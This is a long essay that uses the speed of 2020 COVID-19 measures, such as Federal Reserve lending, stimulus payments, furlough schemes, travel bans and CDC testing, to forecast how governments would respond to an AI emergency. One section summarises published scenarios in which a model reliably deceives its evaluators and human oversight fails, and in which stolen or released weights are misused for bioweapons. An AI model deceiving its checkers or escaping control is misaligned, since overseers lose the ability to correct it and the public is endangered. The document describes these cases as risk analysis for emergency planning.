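# What COVID-19 response speeds predict about institutional reaction to an AI crisis

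## What is being compared?

In 2020 governments responded to the COVID-19 pandemic with many measures, including travel bans, stay-at-home orders, diagnostic tests, emergency loans and vaccines. Some were in place within days, while others took months, sometimes in the same country and under the same officials. Because these measures all addressed the same emergency, we can compare how quickly governments completed different kinds of task while the crisis stayed roughly the same. Governments have much less practice with emergencies caused by artificial intelligence (AI), and the record of 2020 may help predict which parts of their response to an AI emergency would be quick and which would be slow.

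One explanation for the differences in speed is that a government acts within days when it already has the legal powers, money, data, staff and delivery systems a task requires, but takes months when it must first create one of them. Officials' alarm matters too, but on this view it cannot make up for a missing laboratory or law. If this explanation is right, we can forecast a good part of a government's reaction to an AI emergency by checking what it already has.

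The explanation would be much weaker if many tasks took months even though nothing was missing, or if governments regularly finished tasks in days despite initially lacking something essential. It would also be much less interesting if another factor better distinguished the fast tasks from the slow ones, such as how much officials disagreed, how many people had to cooperate, or how technically difficult the work was. One exception would not refute it, because it describes a tendency.

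### The pandemic from January to December 2020

On 31 December 2019, the World Health Organization's office in China picked up a local health commission's notice about cases of viral pneumonia in Wuhan (WHO 2020, *Listings of WHO's response to COVID-19*). Chinese and Australian scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January. CDC, the US public health agency, confirmed the first US case on 20 January, according to its museum timeline. Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, went into lockdown on 23 January. WHO declared an international public health emergency on 30 January, and the US health secretary declared a domestic one the next day.

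The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical tests in the United States, cleared the CDC's COVID-19 test kit on 4 February. On 8 February, a public health laboratory in New York reported that the kits gave unreliable results. Three weeks later, on 29 February, the FDA began letting certain laboratories use their own tests before it had finished reviewing them.

WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and the US president declared a national emergency on 13 March. On 17 March the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (2020), announced a Commercial Paper Funding Facility to buy the short-term debt that companies use to cover their running costs. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March, according to Science News' *This COVID-19 pandemic timeline shows how fast the coronavirus took over*. Full Fact's *When did lockdown begin in the UK?*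 (2020) dates the British lockdown to 23 March, when the prime minister first told people they must stay at home. It was correcting Matt Hancock, then health secretary, who had said that lockdown began on 16 March, when he told Parliament that unnecessary social contact should cease. On 27 March the CARES Act became law in the United States, funding payments of $1,200 per adult and loans to small businesses.

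The slower measures came over the rest of the year. On 9 April the Federal Reserve announced the Main Street Lending Program, a $600 billion scheme for small and medium-sized firms, though Shiren noted in *COVID-19 Update* that it was not yet accepting applications. It became fully operational on 6 July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Statement from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Main Street Lending Program* (2020). Human trials of a first vaccine had begun in mid-March, and on 30 April the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to fund several candidates while they were still in trials. On 3 September WHO recommended steroids, which were cheap and familiar drugs, for severe cases. FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December. According to the CDC, 2.8 million people in the United States had received a dose by the end of the month, against a national goal of 20 million.

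### Three lags

The total length of a response does not show which stage took the time. Economists who study recessions therefore distinguish an inside lag from an outside lag. Macmillan's textbook account, *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*, defines the inside lag as the time between a shock to the economy and the policy action that responds to it, and the outside lag as the time between that action and its influence on the economy. A central bank can decide on a change and carry it out in less than a day, but the change takes about six months to affect economic activity. A legislature has the opposite problem, a long inside lag, because it can take a long time to pass anything.

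Milton Friedman had drawn a finer division in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948). He separated the lag between the need for action and the recognition of that need, the lag between recognition and action, and the lag between action and its effects. The terms needed for emergencies are close to his:

- Recognition lag is the time between the start of a problem and the moment the responsible body knows of it.
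- Decision lag is the time between knowing of the problem and ordering a response.
- Implementation lag is the time between ordering a response and its taking effect.

A leaking pipe behind a kitchen wall involves all three lags. The recognition lag is the days before anyone notices the damp. The decision lag is the evening the owners spend arguing about whether to call a plumber. The implementation lag runs from the phone call until the water stops, which may take ten minutes if there is a valve under the sink, or a week if the plumber has to order a part.

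The names need defining because textbooks use them differently. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong applies "implementation lag" to the delay between recognising a problem and enacting a policy, most of which is decision lag in the sense above. Lumen Learning's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal & Monetary Policy* starts the implementation lag only once the government has passed its bill, which is closer to the meaning here. "Taking effect" also needs defining. A lending programme takes effect when it can buy loans, and a stay-at-home order when people have to obey it. Whether firms then survive or infections fall is a separate matter, which belongs to what economists call the outside lag, so a quick response can still be a weak one. Friedman suspected that policies that take longer to start are felt sooner once they have started. Government spending takes longest to start, but he expected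 people to feel it soonest after that.

Separating the lags changes how some of the 2020 dates look. CDC applied for authorisation of its test on 3 February and received it a day later, so the weeks of delay came afterwards, in implementation. The dates for the two lending programmes mark different milestones, since the commercial paper fund was announced on 17 March, while Main Street was fully open on 6 July. Comparing those dates would make the commercial paper fund look faster than it was, so a fair comparison needs the same milestone for both.

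A lag can also be zero. Unemployment insurance pays out more in a recession without any new decision, because more people apply and qualify under rules that lawmakers set years earlier. Macmillan treats such automatic stabilisers as a kind of fiscal policy with no inside lag.

### Reuse tasks and build tasks

A reuse task is a crisis task that a government can do with legal powers, money, data and staff already in place. A build task is one that it cannot do until it has created some missing capacity, data, expertise or legal power. A task's category depends only on what the responsible body had on the day it faced the task, not on how long the task took. If "reuse" meant "quick", the claim that reuse tasks are quick would be true by definition.

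The commercial paper fund is a convenient example. Covington, in *Federal Reserve Establishes Commercial Paper Funding Facility to Support Flow of Credit* (2020), described it as broadly similar to a fund that the Federal Reserve had set up in the autumn of 2008, and as resting on the same emergency power, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. Lawyers and officials had a design to copy and a law to act under. The inputs to check, with a case of each from 2020, are these:

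| Input | What it means | A case from 2020 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A law in force that permits the act | In place: the Federal Reserve's emergency lending power | Covington |
| Money | Funds that the body may already spend | Missing: the $1,200 payments had no funding before the CARES Act | CDC |
| Data | Facts without which the task cannot go ahead | Missing: proof that a vaccine worked, which for Pfizer-BioNTech came from a trial of 44,000 people | CDC |
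| Staff and expertise | People who already know how to do the work | In place: on 7 January CDC organised its response around a plan for MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease | CDC |
| Delivery system | The channel that carries the measure to the people who need it | In place: an existing grant programme through which CDC sent $631 million to health departments in April | CDC |

Friedman's article contains an early version of the idea. He thought that a central bank could buy or sell securities very promptly. Changing taxes would take considerably longer, because taxpayers and officials have to learn of the change, adjust their procedures and get new forms. Changing public spending on goods and services would take longest, because projects need time to get under way. His ranking largely follows how much each policy requires people to set up. He also thought that advance planning would not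 remove the delay in taxes and spending, which suggests that even well-prepared tasks may take time. But he called much of this analysis "highly conjectural", so it provides little evidence for the explanation.

Some tasks are hard to classify as reuse or build. In March 2020, CDC created a network to track COVID-19 hospital admissions by modifying the networks it already ran for influenza and another respiratory virus. That counts as reuse because the staff and reporting channels existed, though someone still had to do the modifying. A single missing input is enough to make a task count as build, but some inputs take far longer to create than others. Congress supplied a great deal of missing money at once when it passed the CARES Act two weeks after the declaration of a national emergency, but nobody could have produced vaccine trial results that quickly. Classifying a task as build therefore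 predicts a delay, whose length depends on the missing input that takes longest to create.

Data is the input most easily called missing after the fact, so it is safer to count it as missing only where a task cannot physically or legally go ahead without it. Officials in a crisis nearly always want more information than they have, and a looser rule would turn almost any slow decision into a build task. WHO's emergency committee, for example, met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly over whether to advise declaring an international emergency, because several members thought they still had too little information for a yes-or-no decision. It met again on 30 January, with the same legal power and procedure, and advised that the outbreak now qualified. Although a defender of the explanation could call the declaration a build task because data was missing on 23 January, under the stricter rule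 the week's delay counts as decision lag on a reuse task. It is also a small piece of evidence that having every input in place does not guarantee a decision.

### What an AI emergency could be

A pattern from a pandemic may not hold for AI, but comparing the two requires a few terms. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights until its output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

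*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes three scenarios in which an AI model threatens national security. One is loss of control, where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. In this scenario, a company hands much of its AI research to a new model. Tests suggest that the model can almost reliably deceive the people who check it, but the company continues because it fears a less careful competitor. Within days or months, nobody at the company can follow what the system is doing. In another scenario, a foreign state steals a model's weights with an insider's help. In the last, a company publishes a model's weights, and users get around its safeguards to develop biological weapons. The paper presents these scenarios as plausible illustrations and makes no claim about how likely they are.

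The theft and the weapons case both lead to large-scale misuse, in which people use a model to do serious harm. In both, copies of the weights are also beyond the developer's control, which matters for response speed. While the developer holds every copy, a government has only one company to deal with, and Wasil and colleagues propose that the government halt development, secure the weights and assemble experts within 48 hours. Once others hold the weights, they argue, the government has few options because nobody can "unrelease" them. A dangerous model that has already been released is therefore a separate kind of emergency, whoever first misuses it.

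Three of the things governments could do in an AI crisis are specific enough to compare with the tasks of the COVID-19 response in 2020. They could halt a model by making its developer stop training it or stop offering it to users. They could evaluate a model by testing what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. They could restrict compute by limiting who may buy chips or use data centres.

Four public bodies would carry much of this work in the United States and Europe. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods and technologies companies need a licence to export. The Commerce Department formally made the 2026 decision that took Anthropic's frontier model Claude Fable 5 offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the same department and tests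 frontier models under agreements with their developers, often before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) puts the number of evaluations at more than 40. The centre has since changed its name to CAISSI, which Associated Press uses in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), but CAISI remains the more familiar name. The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, does similar testing for the British government. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel a developer to act on its findings, though Transformer judges that UK AISI has more influence on the rest of its government. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act.

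## Why did some pandemic money arrive in days and some after months?

Governments differ in many ways that could affect their speed, such as the size of their civil services and how well their leaders work together. Comparing programmes that one institution ran in the same few months removes most of these differences. In 2020 the Federal Reserve, the US tax agency, the state unemployment offices and the UK tax agency each ran at least two emergency money programmes. If missing inputs explain the delays, the programmes missing more inputs should have started later than others at the same institution.

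### Two lending programmes at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve first bought commercial paper on 14 April, 28 days after it announced the fund, according to Boyarchenko, Crump and colleagues (2022). BNN Bloomberg's *Fed bought US$12 million in one day of Main Street loan purchases* (2020), citing the central bank's weekly accounts, reported that it bought its first Main Street loans on 15 July, nine days after that programme opened. That was 97 days after the Federal Reserve announced the programme on 9 April, and more than 100 days after the end of March, when it first made its intention public, according to Arseneau, Fillat and colleagues (2022).

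The two programmes started from quite different positions:

| Input | Commercial paper fund | Main Street |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | In place: section 13(3), with the Treasury secretary's approval | In place: the same section |
| Money | In place: $10 billion from an existing Treasury fund | Missing until the CARES Act of 27 March; the Treasury then planned to put in $75 billion |
| Data | In place: credit ratings and market prices | No ratings or market prices, though banks could assess the borrowers |
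| Staff and expertise | In place, with help from outside firms | Missing: loan officers, and experience of supporting loans to firms of this size |
| Delivery system | Mostly in place: dealers, a trading platform and a clearing house | Missing: an agreement with lenders and a portal for submitting loans |

Commercial paper is a fairly standard product with an established market. Dealers already sold it for hundreds of companies, an electronic platform handled the trades, and a clearing house settled them. The Federal Reserve set up a company to buy three-month paper through these channels. It hired the investment firm PIMCO to manage the purchases and the bank State Street to hold the paper. Boyarchenko and colleagues write that it drew on the blueprints from 2008 for the legal, trading and risk-management arrangements.

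Loans to medium-sized firms have no such market. A bank negotiates each loan with a customer it knows and usually keeps the loan afterwards, so the Federal Reserve had no standard terms to copy. To lend directly to thousands of firms, it would have had to hire many loan officers when banks needed theirs. It decided instead to let banks make the loans and to buy 95 percent of each one. The bank kept the other 5 percent, which gave it a reason to choose borrowers carefully.

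That solved the staffing problem but created other work. Officials had to set a single interest rate and repayment period, because pricing each loan separately would have required a complex model. They wrote an agreement for lenders and added a clause to prevent the Federal Reserve from handing bad loans back, which many lenders feared. Since the law required them to protect taxpayers, they projected losses under several economic scenarios. They also published the terms for comment and revised them several times. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston built a portal where banks could register and submit loans, with checks against fraud and mistakes. Arseneau and colleagues conclude that building this infrastructure from scratch delayed the launch relative to programmes that could use existing systems. They all worked for the Federal Reserve System, so they had some reason to blame the task rather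 than the institution, but their list of what had to be built is specific and plausible.

The commercial paper fund fits the explanation less well than it first appears to, because having a ready-made design apparently saved little or no time. According to the Federal Reserve's *CPFF Transaction Data*, the original fund was announced on 7 October 2008 and began buying 20 days later, on 27 October. The revived fund took 28 days. Both were probably fairly quick because the commercial paper market already had the systems they needed.

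The Federal Reserve may also have been in less of a hurry in 2020. Borrowing conditions improved considerably in the weeks after the announcement, and BNN Bloomberg (2020) attributed the low demand for the fund to the pledge itself, which had drawn ordinary lenders back. A four-week wait mattered less if the pledge was already restoring lending. In the same round-up of programmes, the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which lends to the securities firms that the Federal Reserve already trades with, went from announcement to launch in three days. It too had a predecessor in 2008, as did four of the nine facilities in a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2021), but its wait was more than three weeks shorter than the fund's.

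Main Street eventually bought 1,830 loans worth $17.5 billion, more than the $4.285 billion of paper that the commercial paper fund bought. But it could buy up to $600 billion. WITF's *Fed's Main Street pandemic support program off to slow start* (2020), an Associated Press report, reported eight loans worth $76.9 million in the first month. About half of the final total came in the last month before the programme closed.

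The Main Street program probably lost some borrowers by starting late. Firms had rushed to borrow in the spring, and Arseneau and colleagues report that demand for loans was much weaker by the time the program opened. But the terms put other firms off, and an earlier opening would not have fixed them or brought in more large banks. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2020) that associations of small businesses and banks considered the terms of some facilities a deterrent. Siegel (2020), in *Fed's Main Street lending program doesn't have many large banks making loans*, found that Bank of America was the only one of the largest banks on the public list of banks willing to lend to new customers.

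Other lending facilities were slow too. The Congressional Oversight Commission (2020), which monitored this spending, found that most of the facilities backed by CARES Act money were still not operating more than eleven weeks after the act became law. By then the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had set out plans for $195 billion of the $454 billion Congress had provided for them, so a shortage of money cannot explain the delay.

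The Paycheck Protection Program suggests that some of Main Street's delay was a choice. This programme, also part of the CARES Act, offered forgivable loans to firms with up to 500 employees and began taking applications about a week after the act passed. Like Main Street, it lent through banks, but it accepted a wider range of lenders. The government guaranteed the loans and expected to forgive most of them, so lenders had little need to judge whether a firm could repay and relied heavily on what applicants certified about themselves. This approach led to a large volume of improper payments.

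The United States could have used Main Street to guarantee bank loans to businesses, as Britain and France did. Arseneau and colleagues say its designers chose not to because they strongly wanted to protect taxpayers. Some of the missing inputs were therefore missing only because officials wanted a careful programme. Even so, a later edition of GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* reports that 30 percent of Main Street loans have had losses or may be at risk of them.

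### Payments to US households

The CARES Act's payments to households make a cleaner comparison because one agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), paid everyone under the same law and with the same staff. The IRS had neither the legal power nor the money to make these payments until 27 March, when the Act provided both for all recipients. Recipients differed in the data the IRS held about them, and therefore in how it could pay them.

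The IRS began paying people 15 days after the act became law, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). In 2008, the agency had needed about ten weeks for similar payments. It drew on that experience, which may explain part of the improvement, but Congress also gave it $500.7 million to administer the payments, up from $270 million in 2008.

More than 81 million payments went out in mid-April. The Tax Policy Center's *The IRS Delivered Economic Impact Payments In Record Time* says the first recipients were people whose 2018 or 2019 tax return the IRS had already processed and whose refund had gone straight into a bank account. For these people, the IRS knew who was eligible, how much to pay and where to send it. By 8 May it had paid more than $200 billion to about 130 million people.

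People who had filed a return without giving bank details had to wait for a cheque or enter their details online, even though the government already knew their income and address. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers within the IRS, counted 64 million such people, or 41 percent of filers, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the Los Angeles Times (2020) put the figure at about 101 million.

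People who earned too little to file a tax return waited longest. The IRS could identify some of them through the federal benefits they received, but about 12 million others had to apply. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Aggressive State Outreach Can Help Reach the 12 Million Non-Filers Eligible* (2020) estimated that the government owed them $12 billion. The IRS announced an online form for non-filers on 10 April, two weeks after the act passed and at about the time the first payments went out, but getting people to use it took far longer. By 31 July, 5.3 million people had used it, according to GAO figures in The Keystone, and at least 8.7 million more may have been eligible but unpaid. In September the IRS was preparing letters to about 9 million people, and the deadline for using the form that year was 21 November.

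Missing records were only part of the reason for these delays. Non-filers are poorer than other people, and some may not have had internet access or known that they qualified. The Tax Policy Center reports that by mid-to-late May, about six in ten working-age adults in poverty had reported receiving a payment, compared with 78 percent of other potentially eligible adults. Still, non-filers had to hear about the form and fill it in only because the IRS did not have their details, while a household with a refund on file did not need to do anything.

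### Three unemployment programmes

US states run their own unemployment insurance under federal rules. They normally decide who qualifies, and for how much, using wage records that employers send in. The CARES Act added three programmes to this system. In *COVID-19* (2021), the Labor Department Office of Inspector General, which audits the department, worked out how long states took on average to make a first payment under each:

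| Programme | What it paid for | Average days from the act to first payment |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation | An extra $600 a week for people receiving benefits | 25 |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Benefits for the self-employed, contractors and others whom regular insurance did not cover | 38 |
| Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation | Up to 13 more weeks for people who had used up their regular benefits | 50 |

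Hardly any of this time was decision lag. Of the 59 states, which under the act include territories, 53 signed up to all three programmes within two days. The act supplied the legal power and the money for each programme. The states were mainly short of staff and delivery systems, since many had too few people to handle the claims and old computer systems. The wait for a first payment ranged from 3 to 111 days across the individual programmes.

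The $600 supplement needed the least new information. States were already paying most of its recipients, and because everyone got the same sum, officials did not have to work out a new amount for each person. The usual explanation for the flat sum is that lawmakers wanted to replace workers' full wages temporarily, but state computers could not quickly calculate a different supplement for everyone. Congress therefore chose a figure close to the gap between the average benefit and the average wage. The flat sum made the programme easier to run, but it also paid some low-wage workers more than they had earned in their jobs.

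Pandemic Unemployment Assistance took 13 days longer, which fits the explanation. Employers do not report wages for the self-employed, so state systems had no record of what most of these applicants had earned. States also had to apply new eligibility rules, and told the auditors the programme was particularly challenging.

The extra 13 weeks of benefits came 12 days after the programme for the self-employed, but should have come well before it if missing data about claimants were the main cause of delay. Everyone who qualified for the extra weeks had already claimed regular benefits, so the states had their work history and had recently been paying them. States may have given the extension a lower priority because most people who lost their jobs in March could draw regular benefits for months before they needed it. In that case, the order of the programmes depended on what officials considered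 urgent as well as on missing data.

Comparing states that ran the same programme gives better evidence about delivery systems. Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021) reports that the inspector general found a "clear correlation" between how modern a state's computer system was and how quickly it made first payments. States with modern systems may also have been better run in other ways, so the computers may not explain the whole difference. But we would expect this pattern if old systems slowed payments.

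The volume of claims was another problem. New claims rose to ten times their earlier level within two or three weeks, and a state with an office, trained staff and a working computer system could still be unable to process them all. An input that is in place for ordinary work can therefore be missing in a crisis. The definition of a reuse task has to account for this, because otherwise almost any large emergency programme would count as reuse if some agency had once done the same thing on a small scale.

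The date of a state's first payment is also a poor guide to how long most people waited. For regular benefits, states without a waiting week are supposed to pay 87 percent of claimants within 21 days. Of the 12 states that the auditors examined closely, only Illinois met that standard for the $600 supplement, though three of the others could not supply usable data. Twenty of the 50 states that answered the auditors' questions had not made all the required checks against other records, such as employers' lists of new hires. The inspector general assumed that 10 percent of payments were improper and, on that basis, estimated that at least $39.2 billion in improper payments was at risk of going undetected.

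### Furlough and self-employment support in the UK

The UK tax agency, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), also ran two schemes at once. The furlough scheme paid employers 80 percent of the wages of staff they had placed on leave, up to £2,500 a month per person. The scheme for the self-employed paid a grant of 80 percent of three months' profits, up to £7,500. The government announced furlough on 20 March and opened it to claims 31 days later, on 20 April. It announced the self-employed scheme on 26 March and opened it 48 days later, on 13 May. These dates come from the National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). Once claims opened, HMRC processed nearly all of them under both schemes within six working days.

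The government announced furlough before it had the legal power to run the scheme. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act on 25 March, and the Treasury used it on 15 April to direct HMRC to set up the scheme. HMRC started work before this direction, relying on spoken advice that the scheme was lawful and deliverable. It also opened both schemes before it had the power to recover overpayments, which it received only in July. A missing legal power therefore need not delay a task when officials are confident that they will get it. Money was not a reported obstacle for either scheme.

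Employers regularly tell HMRC whom they pay and how much, so the agency could check furlough claims against returns filed by 19 March, the day before the announcement. For the self-employed, it had only annual returns, the latest for the 2018–19 tax year. It gave about 47,000 people who had missed the January deadline until 23 April to file and still qualify. HMRC had managers and project teams with recent experience from Brexit, but too few trained fraud investigators. It also lacked a delivery system for both schemes, because it had no existing wage-support scheme to adapt and no online service for claims.

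Furlough was a build task by the definition used here, but HMRC's computer specialists built the service in four weeks, using an existing contract with a supplier. A major project normally takes them 18 months or more. They had simple rules to program and recent records on the people concerned, and they worked through weekends and Easter. HMRC could not create every missing input that quickly. It expected to need up to 18 months to recruit and train additional investigators for complex cases, so it decided to move existing ones from tax work.

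The reason the self-employed waited 17 days longer is less clear. The older records may be one reason, especially since HMRC accepted late returns until 23 April. But HMRC and the Treasury had worked on furlough first, so the second scheme may have paid later just because work on it started later. The British comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the stimulus payments, where the IRS began paying one group while still asking another for its details.

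The speed of both schemes also depended on whom they left out. To limit fraud, the government restricted them to people with current tax records. The National Audit Office cites outside estimates that this excluded about 1.3 million people, including 0.2 million who had recently become self-employed, 0.4 million short-term or freelance workers who were missing from payrolls, and 0.7 million company directors who paid themselves in dividends. Some of them may have been able to carry on working. Missing records delayed payments in the United States, but in Britain they meant that people received nothing from these schemes. The figures of 31 and 48 days don't count people who were never paid, so they make the British record look somewhat better than it was.

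Limiting the schemes to known taxpayers did not prevent large losses. HMRC made many payments before checking them fully, and 9 percent of furloughed employees in an official survey said they had worked at their employer's request, which the rules forbade. Credit Connect's *Covid-19 rescue schemes lost £4.5bn to error and fraud* (2022) cites a later National Audit Office estimate that fraud and error accounted for £4.5 billion of the £96.9 billion spent, or about 4.6 percent. The auditors' estimates ranged from £3.2 billion to £6.3 billion, according to the Evening Times.

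The National Audit Office also compared Britain with nine other OECD countries. Most of them opened their schemes to employers sooner than Britain did, and eight of the nine already had one that they could adapt. Germany and France had long helped companies to pay staff on reduced hours during downturns. This gives only limited support to the idea that existing schemes made payments faster, because six of the nine countries set up new schemes in 2020, and where a country had both an old scheme and a new one, the auditors timed the new one. An old scheme could still have helped by providing experienced staff and rules to borrow from, but that is a weaker advantage than having a scheme ready to use, and we can't tell from the comparison how many days it saved.

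## Why did movement restrictions take days and testing months?

An emergency payment helps nobody until the government has found the recipients and sent them money. An order to stay at home or not to board a plane requires less of the government because the public and the airlines mostly carry it out. Testing for a new disease requires more, since somebody has to design the test, manufacture it and run it on thousands of samples a day. The US health department, HHS, which includes CDC and FDA, was involved in both border restrictions and testing in early 2020.

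### Orders that needed only a signature

On 31 January 2020, the day the health secretary declared an emergency, *Proclamation 9984* (Trump, 2020) barred most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days from entering the United States. The ban took effect two days later. The president already had the legal power to impose it, because the Immigration and Nationality Act lets him suspend the entry of foreigners when he finds that their entry would harm the country's interests. The means to enforce it also existed. The State Department handled visas, Homeland Security had officers at the ports of entry, and airlines could refuse to board passengers.

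The ban reduced travel from China without stopping it, because it did not apply to US citizens and Trump exempted permanent residents, many close relatives and air crew. One reason Trump gave for the ban was that the government was "unable to effectively evaluate and monitor all of the travelers" still arriving. More than 14,000 people a day had travelled from China in the 2019 fiscal year, and CDC was carrying out enhanced screening at only five airports. The government could not check everyone who came, so it reduced the number by restricting entry, which it already had the power to do.

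Later bans copied the first one. On 14 March Trump extended the restrictions to the United Kingdom and Ireland, again with effect two days later. His proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Suspension of Entry as Immigrants and Nonimmigrants of Certain Additional Persons* (2020), begins by referring to the January ban.

State governors could act even faster. California's order of 19 March took effect immediately. Illinois and New York announced theirs the next day, and these took effect on 21 and 22 March respectively. The governors used emergency and public health laws that their legislatures had passed long before. California exempted the "critical infrastructure" sectors that the federal government had already defined for security planning, so it did not have to draw up its own list of essential industries.

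The Public Health Service Act of 1944 allows health officials to keep people out of the US if they might bring in a dangerous disease. CDC used this power on 20 March for the border measure known as Title 42, which let border agents expel people arriving from Mexico or Canada, including many who wanted to claim asylum, without the usual immigration hearings. HHS had no regulation setting out how to use the power against people in this way, so it issued one the same day and skipped the usual public consultation.

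| Order | Legal power already in place | Decided | In force | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on entry from China | Immigration and Nationality Act | 31 January 2020 | 2 February 2020 | 8 November 2021 |
| California's stay-at-home order | State emergency and public health laws | 19 March 2020 | 19 March 2020 | 15 June 2021 |
| Title 42 border order | Public Health Service Act | 20 March 2020 | 20 March 2020 | 11 May 2023 |

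These implementation lags of zero to two days match the explanation's prediction for reuse tasks. They exclude the decision lag, which could be much longer. Title 42 came seven weeks after the first entry ban, although the law behind it was 76 years old.

Britain's border policy is a clearer exception. Ministers could have restricted international travel within days, because the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 already allowed them to regulate it, but they chose not to use this power for months. In January they only asked travellers from Wuhan to isolate themselves, and in February they extended the request to travellers from some other places. According to UA.News' *Covid inquiry*, which relays a report in the Guardian, they introduced no further restrictions until June. By April, 93 percent of countries and territories had restricted their borders in some way, according to the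 report on testing, contact tracing and isolation by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett.

### Lifting the orders

Some of these restrictions took much longer to end than to impose. Trump set no end date for the entry ban. He required the health secretary to recommend every 15 days whether to continue, change or end it, but the ban lasted 21 months, until President Biden replaced it and several similar ones with a vaccination requirement.

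Title 42 began as a 30-day measure. CDC extended it by another 30 days in April 2020 and then indefinitely in May. On 1 April 2022 the agency announced that the order was no longer necessary and would end on 23 May. States that wanted to keep it sued, and a federal judge in Louisiana stopped CDC from ending it, partly because the agency had not consulted the public first. In November another federal judge ruled that the policy was unlawful, but the Supreme Court left it in place while the states pursued their case. It ended on 11 May 2023, when the federal public health emergency expired.

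CDC put its Title 42 order into force on the day it signed it, but took 405 days to end it. CDC was able to impose the order without public consultation because of the emergency, but a judge in Louisiana did not accept the same justification when the agency tried to withdraw the order. Politics also played a part, because the order let border agents turn people away quickly and so had supporters whose main concern was immigration.

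Restrictions do not always last this long. The governor of Texas set his stay-at-home order to expire on 30 April 2020 and let it lapse. Most other states had lifted theirs by the summer, and California relaxed its rules long before it formally withdrew the order. How long an order lasts probably depends more on whether it expires unless someone renews it, and on whether anyone benefits from keeping it, than on any general rule about emergency powers.

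### From the test design to the faulty kits

CDC started work on its test in mid-January, soon after scientists published the virus's genome. The test looked for the virus's genetic material in a swab from a patient. Short pieces of DNA called primers attach to chosen parts of the genome so that a machine can copy those parts many times. Other pieces, called probes, bind to the copies so that they can be detected. A laboratory with the right machine needs little more than the primers, probes and instructions, which CDC planned to send out as a kit.

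CDC chose its Respiratory Virus Diagnostic Laboratory, which worked on the related diseases SARS and MERS, to develop the COVID-19 test kit. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the laboratory had two or three scientists and an annual budget of about $200,000 to $300,000 before the pandemic. It was a research laboratory and had no procedures for manufacturing test kits. Its lead scientist started with the procedures of CDC's influenza laboratory, but some of them applied only to influenza, so new ones had to be written while the kit was being developed.

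Even so, CDC designed the test quickly. FDA authorised it on 4 February, 25 days after the genome appeared, and CDC told the auditors that it had produced kits faster than in past outbreaks because molecular technology had improved. The problems arose in manufacturing and checking the kits, which CDC sent to public health laboratories before it had finished quality control. KQED's *CDC Report*, an NPR story about an unpublished internal review, says that CDC's laboratory had used the wrong quality control protocols. Officials there knew the kit had a high failure rate but decided not to recall it.

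Before using the kit on patients, each public health laboratory had to confirm that it worked. Within days some found that it could give a positive signal when the sample contained no virus. Until other laboratories could confirm their kits, CDC's own clinical laboratory was the only one in the country able to test people. CDC looked for the cause for about three weeks. On 26 February CDC and FDA let laboratories leave out one of the kit's three sets of primers and probes, and by the end of the month CDC had a working replacement.

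The laboratory lacked staff and manufacturing procedures, which makes this look like a build task. However, the inspector general says only that these weaknesses "may have contributed" to the failure, and a well-staffed laboratory could have made a similar mistake. Some of the missing expertise also existed elsewhere in CDC, whose influenza laboratory produces a test kit every year. CDC gave the work to a different laboratory because it divided responsibility by disease, and it had no established way to move staff and space to a small laboratory that suddenly became important.

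BuzzFeed News, which obtained documents from the investigation, put more of the blame on Congress, several administrations and CDC's leaders, reporting that they had neglected the agency's laboratories for decades. That supports the explanation in a different way, since years of low spending would leave a laboratory without the staff it needed in 2020.

The faulty kits explain only the first part of the delay. CDC normally relies on public health laboratories early in an outbreak and expects commercial manufacturers to supply the large numbers of tests needed later. It eventually sent kits to 110 public health laboratories, which could not have tested a country of 330 million people even if every kit had worked on 8 February. Testing on that scale had to come from hospitals and commercial laboratories.

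### How an emergency declaration slowed hospital laboratories

Many hospital laboratories design tests for their own patients. In ordinary times, the FDA mostly chose not to review such tests if the same certified laboratory made and used them. Under that policy, a university hospital with the right machines could have copied the published design of a COVID-19 test, checked that it worked and started testing.

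On 4 February the health secretary made a second declaration, separate from January's general public health emergency. *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization)* (2021) points out that the January announcement had not mentioned FDA. The February declaration allowed FDA to issue emergency use authorisations, which let people use a medical product before it has full approval. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a developer must normally give "reasonable assurance" that a product is safe and effective, but in an emergency it is enough to have a reasonable belief that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

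The declaration made it easier for companies to sell test kits but harder for hospital laboratories to use their own tests. FDA held that once the declaration was in force, any laboratory wanting to use its own COVID-19 test also needed an emergency authorisation. Laboratories that had faced almost no federal review now had to submit data on how often their tests gave false results, but in February the United States had few confirmed cases and developers struggled to obtain patient samples.

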